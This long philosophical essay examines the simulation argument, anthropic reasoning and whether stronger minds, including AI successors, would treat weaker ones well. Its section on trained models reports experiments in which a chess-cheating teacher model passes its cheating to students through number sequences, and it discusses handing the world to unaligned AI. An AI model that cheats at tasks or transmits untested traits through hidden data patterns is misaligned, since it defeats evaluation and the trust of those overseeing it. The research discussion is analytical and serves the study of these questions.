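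A popular version of the simulation argument, set out in Preposterous Universe's *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* (2016), assumes that we are typical of all observers and that most observers live in simulations. It concludes that we probably do too. To reach that conclusion, it has to assume that minds like the top-level simulators are rare, so it can't also show that those simulators are typical.

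My traits may also be poor evidence about a simulator because it may have chosen them. Novelists write about murderers without being murderers, and a cruel simulator might populate a world with gentle people. If the simulator instead set initial conditions and let history run, my traits would show what that sort of history tends to produce. They would be good evidence about the simulator only if its own history was similar.

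### Counting simulators by the minds they create

Even if I learned that 99 percent of simulators are kind, I couldn't conclude that mine probably is, because harsh simulators might run more simulations. Suppose each kind simulator runs one simulation and each harsh one runs 1,000. Out of 100 simulators, the 99 kind ones would run 99 simulations in total, and the harsh one would run 1,000. If every simulation has the same population, about 91 percent of simulated people have a harsh simulator.

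This is the formula for selection by power again, with each sort of simulator's chance of gaining power replaced by the number of minds it creates. There may be a reason for the numbers to differ in this direction. *Does the simulation argument even need simulations?* suggests that even if most civilizations run few simulations, partly for ethical reasons, civilizations without such concerns could run enormous numbers.

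Most simulated people could instead have kind simulators, because the result depends on the number of minds, not the number of simulations. If each kind simulation contains 10 billion people and each harsh one contains a million, about 99.9 percent of simulated people have a kind simulator. A civilization that thought creating happy lives was good might create many of them.

These calculations assume that kind and harsh simulators exist in the same world. If I am unsure which sort exists, the choice between self-sampling and self-indication matters too. Suppose I think two worlds are equally likely, one with 100 kind simulators that run one simulation each and one with 100 harsh simulators that run 1,000 each. Everyone in the simulations has evidence like mine, and my reference class contains only them. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the odds stay even, because a random member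 of the class would be certain to have evidence like mine in either world. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the harsh world.

Carlsmith points out that SIA particularly favours worlds whose simulators are obsessed with simulating you. If mature civilizations have far more citizens than simulated people, and both are in your reference class, SSA can count against there being any simulators, as it did against galactic civilizations.

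### Why anyone would run a simulation

How a simulator treats people may depend more on its purpose than on its kindness. If it wants to study history, it needs events to unfold as they would have without it. Bostrom notes that a simulation's purpose might require the simulator not to interfere. A simulator studying history would not stop a famine, and would have no reason to cause one that the starting conditions did not produce.

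A simulator might also stop the simulation once it had its results. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, quotes the writer Peter Jenkins's suggestion that simulators would do this at about the time the people inside learned to build their own simulations, to avoid simulations within simulations. Thomas considers this highly speculative, but thinks the risk may be worth taking seriously if we have good grounds for thinking we are simulated.

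A simulator that wanted entertainment would have more reason to interfere. It might arrange disasters and rescues, or give most of its attention to a few interesting people. Thomas argues that someone whose life seems too dull to simulate could still be part of a whole world run for the sake of its more interesting inhabitants. Her dullness may also be too weak as evidence to show that she isn't simulated. Carlsmith supposes that simulated people outnumber everyone else by a billion to one, and that a dull life is a million times as likely outside a simulation as inside one. The odds that she is in a simulation would still be 1,000 to 1.

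A civilization might also run simulations to find out what other civilizations value or believe. It might be unsure of its answers to philosophical questions and want to know how many independent civilizations reach the same answers. Or it might want to predict the choices of civilizations it can't contact, which is how Bostrom thinks the members of a cosmic host might coordinate.

This motive counts especially against step 3, because such a simulator can learn the most from minds unlike its own. If it simulates one civilization of each of 1,000 types, including its own, only one of them resembles the simulator. The simulator might take the values it discovers very seriously and still care little about the simulated people who hold them. For example, it could use a simulation of humans to work out a fair bargain with real humans in a distant galaxy, keep its side of the bargain, and delete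 the simulation.

A simulator might instead want the people it simulates to have good lives, either for their sake or, as in Paul Almond's proposal to run kind simulations, in the hope that its own simulator will be kind. Such a simulator would be the most likely to interfere on our behalf, but our world shows little sign of such interference.

### Suffering as evidence

If we live in a simulation, the suffering in our world is some of the best evidence about how our simulator treats us. One might expect a simulator that cared about us and could prevent this suffering to have done so. This is the problem of evil from the philosophy of religion, with a simulator in place of God.

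The world also contains a great deal of pleasure, which a cruel simulator could have left out. Suppose I start out thinking that a third of simulated people have a kind simulator, a third an indifferent one and a third a cruel one. Suppose too that an indifferent simulator has a 20 percent chance of producing a mixture of pleasure and suffering like ours, while a kind or cruel one has only a 2 percent chance. Given the mixture we see, I should think there is an 83 percent chance that my simulator is indifferent, and about an 8 percent chance each that it is kind or cruel. These figures are invented, but the evidence will favour indifference as long as a simulator that isn't trying to make us either happy or miserable is more likely than the others to produce a mixed world.

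One reply is that a kind simulator might have a good reason not to interfere. Bostrom compares such a simulator to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally inject the child with a serum that would guarantee this, but they refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. If half of kind simulators have such a reason, and those simulators are as likely as indifferent ones to produce a mixed world, the probability of a kind simulator rises from 8 percent back to its initial value of one third.

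But the parents only give up a way of controlling their child's career. It is much harder to think of a reason for a kind simulator to let children die in pain. The more suffering a simulator will accept for a research project or a principle, the less its kindness helps us. Bostrom also allows that the constraints on a powerful being might lapse later, so it could treat people better once the simulation has served its purpose. This is possible, but nothing we have observed supports it.

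Another reply is that much of the suffering may not be real, because a simulator might give conscious experiences to only a few people and fake the rest. But a person in severe pain knows that her own suffering is real.

We would also expect the mixture of pleasure and suffering if we had evolved without a simulator. It is therefore evidence against a kind simulator that interferes, but it doesn't help us decide between an indifferent simulator and none.

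The suffering in our history also matters for the weighting by minds. Suppose kind civilizations run 10,000 simulations, only 100 of which contain a history as painful as ours, while harsh civilizations run 300, all of which contain one. Kind civilizations then run about 97 percent of all simulations, but harsh ones run 75 percent of those that could be ours. So even if most simulated people are treated well, their simulators may be ones that create much happier worlds than this one.

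### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

All of this weighting depends on the indifference principle, since the share of simulated people with a harsh simulator matters to me only if I could be any of them. The strongest argument for the principle involves exact duplicates. In a thought experiment from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Dr. Evil is safe in a battle station on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. He receives a message that his enemies have created a duplicate of him, in a replica of the station, who has just read the same message. They will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders.

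Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the real Dr. Evil, because everything he can see or remember would be the same either way. If he gives himself a 50 percent chance of being the duplicate, he has a strong reason to surrender, even though nobody can harm the real Dr. Evil.

Elga also offers a derivation. While a man called Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and duplicate him whatever the result. When the two men wake, each should be 10 percent confident of heads. In a variant, the researchers let only Al wake if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes should again be 10 percent confident of heads. Now suppose that a man in the original case learns that he is either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails. He has the same information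 as the man who wakes in the variant, so he should also be 10 percent confident of heads. That is possible only if he previously thought he was equally likely to be either man. If he had been 80 percent confident that he was Al, he would now be about 31 percent confident of heads.

Critics have called this reasoning circular. A man who wakes in the variant should be 10 percent confident of heads only if he was as likely to be the duplicate as Al, which is what Elga set out to show. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more broadly that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a reason to give heads a probability of exactly one half. Dr. Evil has no such information about which man he is, so it may be more accurate for him to have no precise probability.

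Even so, Dr. Evil would find it hard to justify being almost certain that he is on the moon, since his duplicate would be almost certain for the same reasons and would be wrong. An imprecise probability that includes a substantial chance of being the duplicate would still give him a reason to worry.

### When the minds are not duplicates

People in simulations need not be exact duplicates of us, so Bostrom's argument requires indifference among people with different experiences. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson shows that this indifference can't hold for every way of dividing people up. He imagines a woman who stubbed her toe last night while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Almost nobody else has had an experience quite like it. He defines a "suman" as either an unsimulated human who has had that experience or a simulated person who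 has not.

Suppose more than 90 percent of people are simulated. Since hardly anyone has had the experience, nearly all simulated people are sumans, so more than 85 percent of all people are sumans. If the woman applies the indifference principle to both facts, she should be more than 90 percent confident that she is simulated and more than 85 percent confident that she is a suman. She must then be more than 75 percent confident that she is both. A simulated suman has not had the experience, so she must be less than 25 percent confident that she stubbed her toe in the way she remembers.

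The obvious reply is that she shouldn't apply the principle to being a suman, because her memory of last night is clearly relevant to whether she is one. Weatherson answers that no formal rule will exclude "suman" and keep "simulated", since each can be defined in terms of the other. Bostrom therefore needs the substantive claim that all of her evidence is equally likely whether or not she is simulated. Weatherson sees no good argument for this claim, which doesn't follow from her merely having no reason to think that her evidence favours one side.

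Carlsmith supports the claim with a thought experiment about a scientist in a white room. She is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with experiences exactly like hers, each facing a button that does nothing. In her place, Carlsmith would not feel comfortable assuming that he was the original. In a variation, the scanner has a small flaw, so the simulated people see different random speckles of light from the ones she sees. As she walks towards the button, she finds a note from a student who has fixed the flaw. Carlsmith doubts that the note should much change her confidence that she is the original.

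This is a good answer for details like speckles or a stubbed toe, which seem unrelated to anyone's reasons for running simulations. It is less convincing for features of our lives that a simulator might care about, such as dullness and suffering. These are also the features we would use to guess what a simulator is like.

Weatherson also questions whether simulated people have the same evidence as us. Someone who sees a dagger may have better evidence than someone who hallucinates one, even if the two can't tell the difference, and someone with eyes may have evidence that a person with only simulated eyes lacks. Carlsmith replies that we can't always rely on such evidence. If you learned that aliens had been putting most people's brains in vats while they slept, you could no longer trust your eyes to show that your brain was still in your head.

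### Evidence from inside a simulation

Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from science done in our world. Birch's *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism* gave one objection to relying on them its name. It seems arbitrary to trust this science about computers but doubt it about the stars, which many simulations would fake. Carlsmith describes a related objection, that the argument undermines itself. If we are in a simulation, our measurements show how computers work here, but computers may work very differently in the world where the simulation is run.

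The second objection is even more serious for claims about the simulators' character. Physics might be the same in both worlds, but everything we know about how intelligent beings treat the weak comes from this one.

Carlsmith avoids both objections by dropping the claims about computing power. He argues only that certain beliefs are inconsistent. If there are 999,999 simulated people like you for every unsimulated one, the chance that you are unsimulated is one in a million. If you are only 20 percent sure that the ratio is that high, the chance that it is and that you are unsimulated is at most one in five million. So a person who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most people like her are simulated, and is sure that she isn't, has to revise one of those beliefs. She could accept a substantial chance that she is simulated, or decide that such simulations almost certainly don't exist.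 Carlsmith finds the second response dogmatic, like concluding that the scientist's button must be broken.

Thomas thinks the argument can go further. He asks what I should expect if I am not simulated, because only then does my evidence tell me about the original world. In his example, there is a 90 percent chance in that case that nobody simulates people like me, and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people like me for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 10 to 1, although the most likely ratio is zero. There are three possibilities to compare:

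| | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| **Unsimulated, in a world without simulations** | 9 |
| **Unsimulated, in a world with simulations** | 1 |
| **Simulated, in a world with simulations** | 100 |

The first two weights come from the 90 and 10 percent figures, and the third comes from the indifference principle. The odds that I am simulated are therefore at least 10 to 1. They could be higher, because the table leaves out simulations in worlds where no original people like me ever lived. If I am in one of those simulations, my simulators are not descended from people like me.

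Carlsmith replies that Thomas has kept the wrong probabilities fixed. I could instead leave the probability of a world without simulations at 90 percent, and split the other 10 percent 100 to 1 between being simulated and being unsimulated in a world with simulations. My chance of being simulated would then be 9.9 percent. This also obeys the indifference principle, but it implies that if I am not simulated, there is only about a 0.1 percent chance that many people like me are.

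Thomas can answer that 0.1 percent is too low, given what we know about computers and our possible descendants. Carlsmith can point to cases where Thomas's method gives a very odd result. Suppose that nearly everything we observe suggests nobody will ever run a simulation, but forecasters who assume that we aren't simulated give a one-in-a-billion chance to a future with a billion billion ancestor simulations. If each simulation has as many people as the unsimulated world, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is a billion to one, and Thomas's method would require us to be almost certain that we are simulated. SIA had a similar weakness, since one very populous hypothesis could determine the answer.

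Bostrom has claimed that if we were about to run many simulations, we should become confident that we live in one. Thomas disagrees. He imagines an original world that runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. Of these 10,101 worlds, 99 percent run no simulations. If the worlds have equal populations, a person who knows only this should think she has a 1 in 10,101 chance of living in the original world. If she then discovers that her world runs simulations, she must live in one of the 101 worlds that do, so her chance of living in the original world rises to 1 in 101.

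She is still probably simulated, and so are most of the simulators in this example, because 100 of those 101 worlds are simulations. A simulator who didn't know its level in such a hierarchy would have reason to wonder how its own simulator would treat it.

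## Successor minds that inherit values

According to step 4, deciders probably share my traits because they and I come from the same population. A successor mind might instead share my traits because people like me made it. Almost nobody in the world speaks Basque, but a Basque speaker's grandchildren may well speak it because their family taught them.

Inherited values give a reason to expect resemblance that doesn't require a random draw or a reference class. Suppose I would spare the weak, but only one mind in 100 would do the same. If a mind with no connection to me decides how I'm treated, it has about a 1 percent chance of sharing this disposition. If makers pass the disposition on 95 percent of the time, a successor that I made has a 95 percent chance of sharing it. We can also study how children, students and machines come to resemble those they learn from, whereas nobody can study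 a distant civilization.

A successor mind will probably resemble many people, and I may be unusual among them. I can infer from its descent that it will resemble its makers, but I also need to know what they are like to judge whether it will resemble me.

### Our successors and other people's

If humans build a superintelligence, it may decide what happens to its surviving predecessors. It would then be a direct descendant of the minds in its power.

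Successors may be the simulators or powerful civilizations that other minds face. If our successors reach an inhabited planet, their descent from us gives the inhabitants no reason to expect a resemblance to themselves, although it gives us a reason to expect one to us. A stronger civilization that reaches Earth may similarly be the successor of some other species. To infer that it resembles us, we would have to assume that its makers did, and that assumption again relies on the sampling argument. If there is a 60 percent chance that its makers shared a particular value of ours, and a 50 percent chance that the value lasted, the chance that it inherited the value is 30 percent. An ancestor simulation is an exception, because the simulators' ancestors were like the people inside it.

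Oesterheld thinks our descendants will be better than we are at working out how to benefit agents elsewhere in the universe. He therefore recommends making sure they cooperate superrationally, and in particular that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. This requires them to inherit a way of making decisions, which they could lose even if they kept all our values.

### How long a value lasts

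Suppose a value survives each succession with probability *f*, independently of the other successions. It then survives *n* successions with probability *f*ⁿ. The chance that it survives 20 successions is 36 percent if *f* is 0.95 and 82 percent if *f* is 0.99. The probability of survival falls below one half at the 14th succession in the first case and at the 69th in the second.

The number of successions matters as much as how faithfully each one passes on values. Twenty human generations take about 500 years, but if AI systems replaced one another every year, 20 successions would take 20 years.

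This model leaves out correction. If predecessors notice and repair half the losses, *f* rises from 0.95 to 0.975, and the value survives 20 successions 60 percent of the time.

It also leaves out selection between lineages. Suppose *f* is 0.95 again, and each mind that has kept the value leaves one successor, while each mind that has lost it leaves 1.1 on average. After 20 successions, only about 14 percent of the living successors would have inherited the value without a break, compared with 36 percent if all minds left the same number of successors.

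Finally, a lineage can regain a lost value, for example because the value is useful. Suppose a lineage that has the value loses it 5 percent of the time at each succession, and a lineage without it gains it equally often. After 20 successions, a successor has a 56 percent chance of having the value if its ancestor had it, and a 44 percent chance if its ancestor did not. Both figures approach 50 percent with further successions. Over a long enough time, a lineage's values depend on which values its circumstances favour, and descent provides almost no evidence that a successor shares its ancestor's values.

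### Three routes of inheritance

| Route | What it copies | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Upbringing and culture** | Genes, and the habits and norms that children learn from adults | Values that adults hold but neither teach nor practise |
| **Brain emulation** | The structure of one person's brain | Whatever depended on her body, her mortality or her need for other people |
| **Artificial minds trained on human records** | Patterns in what people have written and recorded | Whatever people did without recording it |

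An accurate emulation would start with all of a person's values, including any she was unaware of. But a thousand emulations of one person would carry on only her values, and she might not be typical of humanity. Their values could also change later. Some think evolution has fixed desires such as curiosity and the wish for company so firmly that an emulation would keep them. Others reply that emulations would not reproduce sexually and would face very different pressures from those that produced these desires.

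Training a successor mind on human records draws on many people, but it copies what they recorded, and what people say about how to treat the weak is often better than how they act. The records also describe much cruelty. A system that learns to predict human writing has to learn about both the ideals and the cruelty, so the values it ends up with may depend on what its developers train it to do next.

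### What trained models take on

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of writing, then on examples of good answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested how these examples affect the stances a model takes. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of two collections of examples, asked them 550 questions about 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Of the relevant examples, 72.3 percent were neutral in WildChat, a collection of people's real conversations with a chatbot, and 67 percent were supportive in Alpaca, which a language model wrote.

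The models' stances moved towards those in the examples. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat made a neutral answer 38 percentage points more likely. Training it on Alpaca made a neutral answer only 1 point more likely, but a supportive answer 15 points more likely. Developers usually train models next on people's preferences between pairs of answers. This stage changed the stances little with two popular sets of preferences, apparently because the answers in each pair rarely differed in values.

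People did not write most of the text these models learned from. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is mostly neutral because the chatbot in the conversations, GPT-3.5, tended to give neutral answers. The new models may therefore have inherited this tendency from an earlier model rather than from people.

The effects of earlier training can also persist when developers train a model on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers according to human preferences and are used to train other models. They built reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and procedure. They then had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

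The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma versions did, and words about relationships lower. This gap was widest at the start of training and narrowed as it went on, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though its method may have preserved more of the original models. So a successor may keep values from its earliest training even when its makers later show it what they prefer, and keeping them helps only if they were good.

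Models can even take on traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, actor or politician and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a correctly formatted sequence and trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction.

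With a Qwen model and Donald Trump as the politician, the student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for a student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. But the effect was almost absent in another model, Ministral, and Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers instructed to love those animals.

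Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the student, a method known as LoRA, but not when they adjusted all of the student's parameters. It also depended on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50 percent with the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent with none.

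A student can take on bad conduct in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the teacher tried to cheat in every game against a chess engine it could not beat honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model, which closed about half of the gap between the original model and the teacher. If each later student closed half of the gap between the original model and its own teacher, about an eighth of the first teacher's influence would be left after three successions.

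Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original research, a preference for owls passed only between models with the same base model. Humans share no base model with an AI, so we can't expect to pass on our values through hidden patterns in numbers. A series of AIs with a common base model might pass on traits that nobody had checked for. The traits might also change as they are passed on, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines whether one trait in a teacher model can strengthen a different trait in its student.

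These experiments make it plausible that artificial successors will take on some of the values of whatever they learn from. But most of the experiments measured answers to questions, and even the chess experiment did not test how a model treats a weaker party.

### When a faithful copy treats us badly

Even a perfect copy of a self-interested mind might treat the original badly, because the copy would care about itself, like the reward-seeking superintelligences in Bostrom's example. If there were only enough electricity to run either Anna's life support or an emulation of her, each would want it for herself.

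A successor could also inherit a habit of neglecting predecessors. People honour the wills of the dead and care for elderly parents, but they also build over old graveyards and clear the forests where chimpanzees live. Suppose only 30 percent of a successor's makers would give up anything for predecessors who could offer nothing in return. If the successor exactly copies the values of one maker chosen at random, it has a 30 percent chance of caring about such predecessors. If instead each succession has a 5 percent chance of removing this concern where it exists or adding it where it doesn't, the chance after 20 successions is about 48 percent, so imperfect copying would be better for the predecessors.

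A successor might also share all its maker's values and still be less kind than she was, because it no longer needed anyone's help.

### Handing the future to a successor unlike us

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people should ever be happy to leave the future to an unaligned AI, one that is not trying to do what they want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If the aligned future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9.

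Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI's own flourishing would recover about 25 percent of the value that people lose by failing to align it, but he thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90 percent. He was mainly asking what an AI would do with the rest of the universe, not how it would treat people on Earth, so a good successor in his sense could still treat them badly.

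He distrusts the idea that we should welcome whatever our artificial descendants choose, as parents might with their children. In his view, comparing them to corporations is just as accurate, and an automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximizing profit might create nothing of value. He also separates whether an AI deserves moral concern from whether we should want it to get its way. We might be obliged not to make an AI suffer and still have good reason to keep it from taking over.

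Christiano argues that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He imagines people simulating a planet until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own, then handing it control of the real world. If every civilization did this, they would in effect swap homes, which Christiano thinks would be better for everyone than accepting a 10 percent risk of extinction. To stop selfish civilizations from taking advantage, the simulators would hand over control only to a civilization that would do the same in their position. He adds that we might be inside such a test, which would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to be generous.

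Christiano expects the simulated civilization to be a good successor because it comes from the same distribution of possible civilizations as we do, even though it did not learn its values from its simulators. This relies again on the assumption in step 3, though here the simulators would have some control over whether it was true. They could also observe how the civilization behaves, which would be much better evidence than likeness alone.

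One objection is that such a test might be too hard to run. The simulators would have to predict what the civilization would do with real power, possibly including how it would run its own simulations, without simulating all of that themselves. The civilization might also behave generously only because it suspected a test. A different reply is that if its values are good enough for us to welcome its rule, it is aligned with us in the way that matters, whether or not anyone designed it to be.

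*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay that quotes Christiano, challenges pessimism about unaligned AIs. According to the essay, people often imagine a paperclip maximizer, or assume that without extraordinary efforts an AI's preferences would be alien or random. The training experiments partly support the essay, since the models' stances were far from random and often followed their training data. But the chess experiment shows that a model can also learn from its predecessor to cheat.

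A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* expects people who reflect deeply on their values to become more altruistic, which would be a reason to keep people in charge. But the commenter admits that no point in the discussion makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less morally valuable.

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking about what they want before doing anything irreversible, and could keep correcting mistakes in what later minds inherit. They might be unable to correct those mistakes once an unaligned successor had control.

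## Whether one's own conduct is evidence of how one will be treated

A person could accept steps 1 to 4 and still doubt that her own conduct is evidence of how stronger minds will treat her. Step 5 can guide her only if her choice about a weaker mind changes her estimate of what a decider will do, and changes it by enough to justify what she gives up in making that choice. Either condition can fail even if most deciders resemble her.

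### The donation ladder

Oesterheld studies this kind of choice with a game he calls the donation ladder. An organizer writes to a long line of players. Each player can give, which adds $5 to the next player's payoff, or keep, which adds $2 to her own. Each cares only about her own money. The organizer tells the players that they all make decisions in similar ways, but not where they are in the line.

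Oesterheld contrasts the ladder, where money moves only down, with a circle of six players, each of whom can give to the next. If the players in the circle played repeatedly, a gift could eventually come back to the giver, although a single player who failed to pass it on would prevent this. On the ladder nothing comes back, however often they play, so a player who follows causal decision theory (CDT) keeps the money.

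A superrational player reasons that whoever is above her faces the same choice and thinks the same way. If she gives, that player has probably given too, and she will receive $5. If she keeps, that player has probably kept, and she will have only her own $2. So she gives, even though the player she helps can't help her. If 100 players all give, they receive $495 in total, compared with $200 if they all keep.

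Civilization B's choice about civilization A and a simulator's choice about the people it simulates both have this form. Oesterheld adds a more familiar ladder, one person at different times. Someone who cares only about her present experiences gets nothing back from her future selves, but treating them well is evidence that her past selves treated her well.

### Players who know their places

Nobody gives if the players know their places in line. Player 1 has nobody above her, so she keeps. Player 2 can work this out, so his own choice is no longer evidence about hers, and he keeps too. Player 3 can work out what player 2 will do, and so on down the line. All 100 players finish with $2, when they could have averaged $4.95.

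Oesterheld points out that player 42 keeps the money only because he has thought about the 41 players above him. He might do better to ignore the players at the top and assume that player 41, whose position is almost the same, will choose as he does. But this is difficult for someone who has already followed the argument. An updateless agent avoids the problem by following whatever policy it would have chosen before it learned its place. It gives even as player 1, when giving costs it $2 and it can't expect a gift.

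Players who know roughly where they are in the order can still have reason to give. Suppose ten players each learn only which pair they belong to (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), and that choices match perfectly within a pair but not between pairs. A member of the top pair has an even chance of being player 2, so giving is worth $2.50 to her and keeping is worth $2. She gives, and the same comparison favours giving in every lower pair. If keeping pays $3, everyone keeps. Players who know only which group of three they belong to would still give when keeping pays $3, because the player above has a two-thirds chance of being in the same group, which makes giving worth about $3.33.

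A civilization that has searched its galaxy for a billion years without finding a rival is like a player who suspects she is near the top. With the original payoffs and perfectly matched choices, it should spare a weaker party only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that someone is above it. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might conceal themselves partly to keep everyone ignorant of their rank. If they all advertised their power, the strongest would know it had nobody to fear and would lose this reason for mercy. But civilizations would also have military reasons to find out who was stronger.

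### How closely choices must match

Few real agents match perfectly. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the player above me cooperates, meaning that she gives, if I give. Let P(C|D) be the probability that she gives if I defect, meaning that I keep. If a gift is worth *b* and keeping pays *c*, giving is worth P(C|C) × *b* to me, and keeping is worth P(C|D) × *b* + *c*. I should therefore give if:

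*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

Oesterheld derives this threshold for two players who can help each other, but it also applies to anyone on the ladder who has a player above her. If the players' choices match 80 percent of the time, the denominator is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, so the benefit must be more than 1.67 times the cost. On the original ladder the benefit is 2.5 times the cost, so giving is worthwhile if choices match more than 70 percent of the time.

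A player who may have nobody above her has to multiply the benefit of mercy by the chance that someone is there. High stakes can make up for a weak correlation between her conduct and her treatment, but not for one close to zero. Suppose civilization B values the territory it would lose by sparing A at 1 unit and its own survival at 200. It thinks a stronger civilization has a 10 percent chance of reaching it, and that sparing A makes this civilization 10 percentage points more likely to spare B. The expected benefit of sparing A is 0.1 × 0.1 × 200, or 2 units, which is more than the territory is worth. If sparing A raised the chance of mercy by only 2 points, the expected benefit would be 0.4 units and B would do better to destroy A.

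Oesterheld is mainly interested in a broader idea he introduced in 2017, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is vast, many distant agents may reason as we do, and we can promote their values, expecting them to promote ours. Even weak correlations can matter because there are so many agents. If my cooperation is evidence that each of a billion agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, I can expect 10 million more cooperators, and any of them may do something I value.

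Someone who wants to know how a decider will treat her can't add up correlations in this way. Her treatment depends only on the few minds that might have power over her, so a 1-point change in each mind's behaviour still changes her prospects by only 1 point.

### A ladder of unknown length

So far each player has known how many people are playing. Suppose instead that the organizer tosses a fair coin to decide whether the ladder has one place or ten, and that keeping now pays $3. All the players choose alike. A player in the long ladder has a 9 in 10 chance of having someone above her, so if everyone gives, she can expect $4.50. In the short ladder she is the only player, so if she gives her $5, no one gets it and she receives nothing.

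Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with only the players in the reference class, she learns nothing about the ladder's length from finding herself on it. Giving is worth half of $4.50, or $2.25, so she keeps. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the long ladder is ten times as likely as the short one, because it has ten times as many players. Giving is then worth 10/11 of $4.50, or $4.09, so she gives.

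| | Probability of ten places | Value of giving | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSA** | 50% | $2.25 | $3 |
| **SIA** | 91% | $4.09 | $3 |

If a person adopted SSA because it supported step 2, it may also weaken her reason to act on step 5, since it makes her less confident that she lives in a world with many minds, some of whom may be above her.

Whether she gives or keeps might also depend on whether her reference class includes people who aren't playing. If it includes 1,000 of them, a random member is almost ten times as likely to be a player when the ladder has ten places. Under SSA, giving is then worth about $4.09, as it is under SIA.

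### Deciding without anthropic probabilities

If the organizer ran this game 1,000 times and everyone gave, there would be about 500 games with one player and 500 with ten. The average payoff would be $4.09 if we weighted all 5,500 players equally, or $2.25 if we weighted all games equally, and both averages are correct.

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that probability is the wrong tool for problems like Sleeping Beauty. Beauty's guess about the coin is right half the time if we count experiments, but not if we count awakenings. He also thinks we should distrust our intuitions about such cases, because our ancestors never faced duplication or this sort of amnesia.

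Choosing between SSA and SIA wouldn't settle what to do. Armstrong notes that an agent who combines SSA with evidential decision theory (EDT) generally makes the same decisions as one who combines SIA with CDT. The ladder shows why, if each player wants to maximize the group's total payoff. With SSA and EDT, she compares an expected total of $22.50 if everyone gives with $16.50 if everyone keeps. With SIA and CDT, she considers only her own gift, which has a 9 in 11 chance of reaching someone and so adds $4.09 on average, compared with $3 for keeping. The ratio between giving and keeping is the same in both comparisons, so she gives in either case.

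Armstrong's alternative, anthropic decision theory, starts from facts that everyone accepts, such as the coin's fairness, the agents' preferences and the fact that identical agents choose alike. He defends it partly with two principles. One is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. The other is that how a problem arose doesn't matter if the agents, choices, probabilities and consequences are the same. A newly created player should therefore choose what she would have committed to before the coin toss if she could have.

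The right choice then depends on what the players care about:

| Each player wants to maximize | Everyone gives | Everyone keeps | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The players' expected total** | $22.50 | $16.50 | Give |
| **The players' expected average** | $2.25 | $3 | Keep |

The first comparison leads to the same choice as SIA, and the second to the same choice as SSA, so players can disagree about whether to give even when they agree on all the facts.

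It is less clear what a selfish player should do. Armstrong observes that identical agents who each want everything for themselves still disagree about which outcomes are best, because "me" refers to a different person for each of them. He also distinguishes two versions of selfishness that lead to different decisions. Someone who worries about how a decider will treat her is asking for selfish reasons, so she can't get a single answer from the theory until she specifies which version she means.

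Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, sees no independent reason for norms that require agents to honour commitments they would have made earlier. On his view, a player who learns that she is at the top of the ladder has no reason to give merely because she would once have promised to.

### Agents who are not identical

Armstrong's principles cover identical agents, but deciders and the minds in their power are rarely identical. He extends the theory with self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that come true if the agents hold them. For example, two different players might each believe that they will either both give or both keep. If each acts on this belief, their choices will match. But if only one of them holds it, she may give and get nothing.

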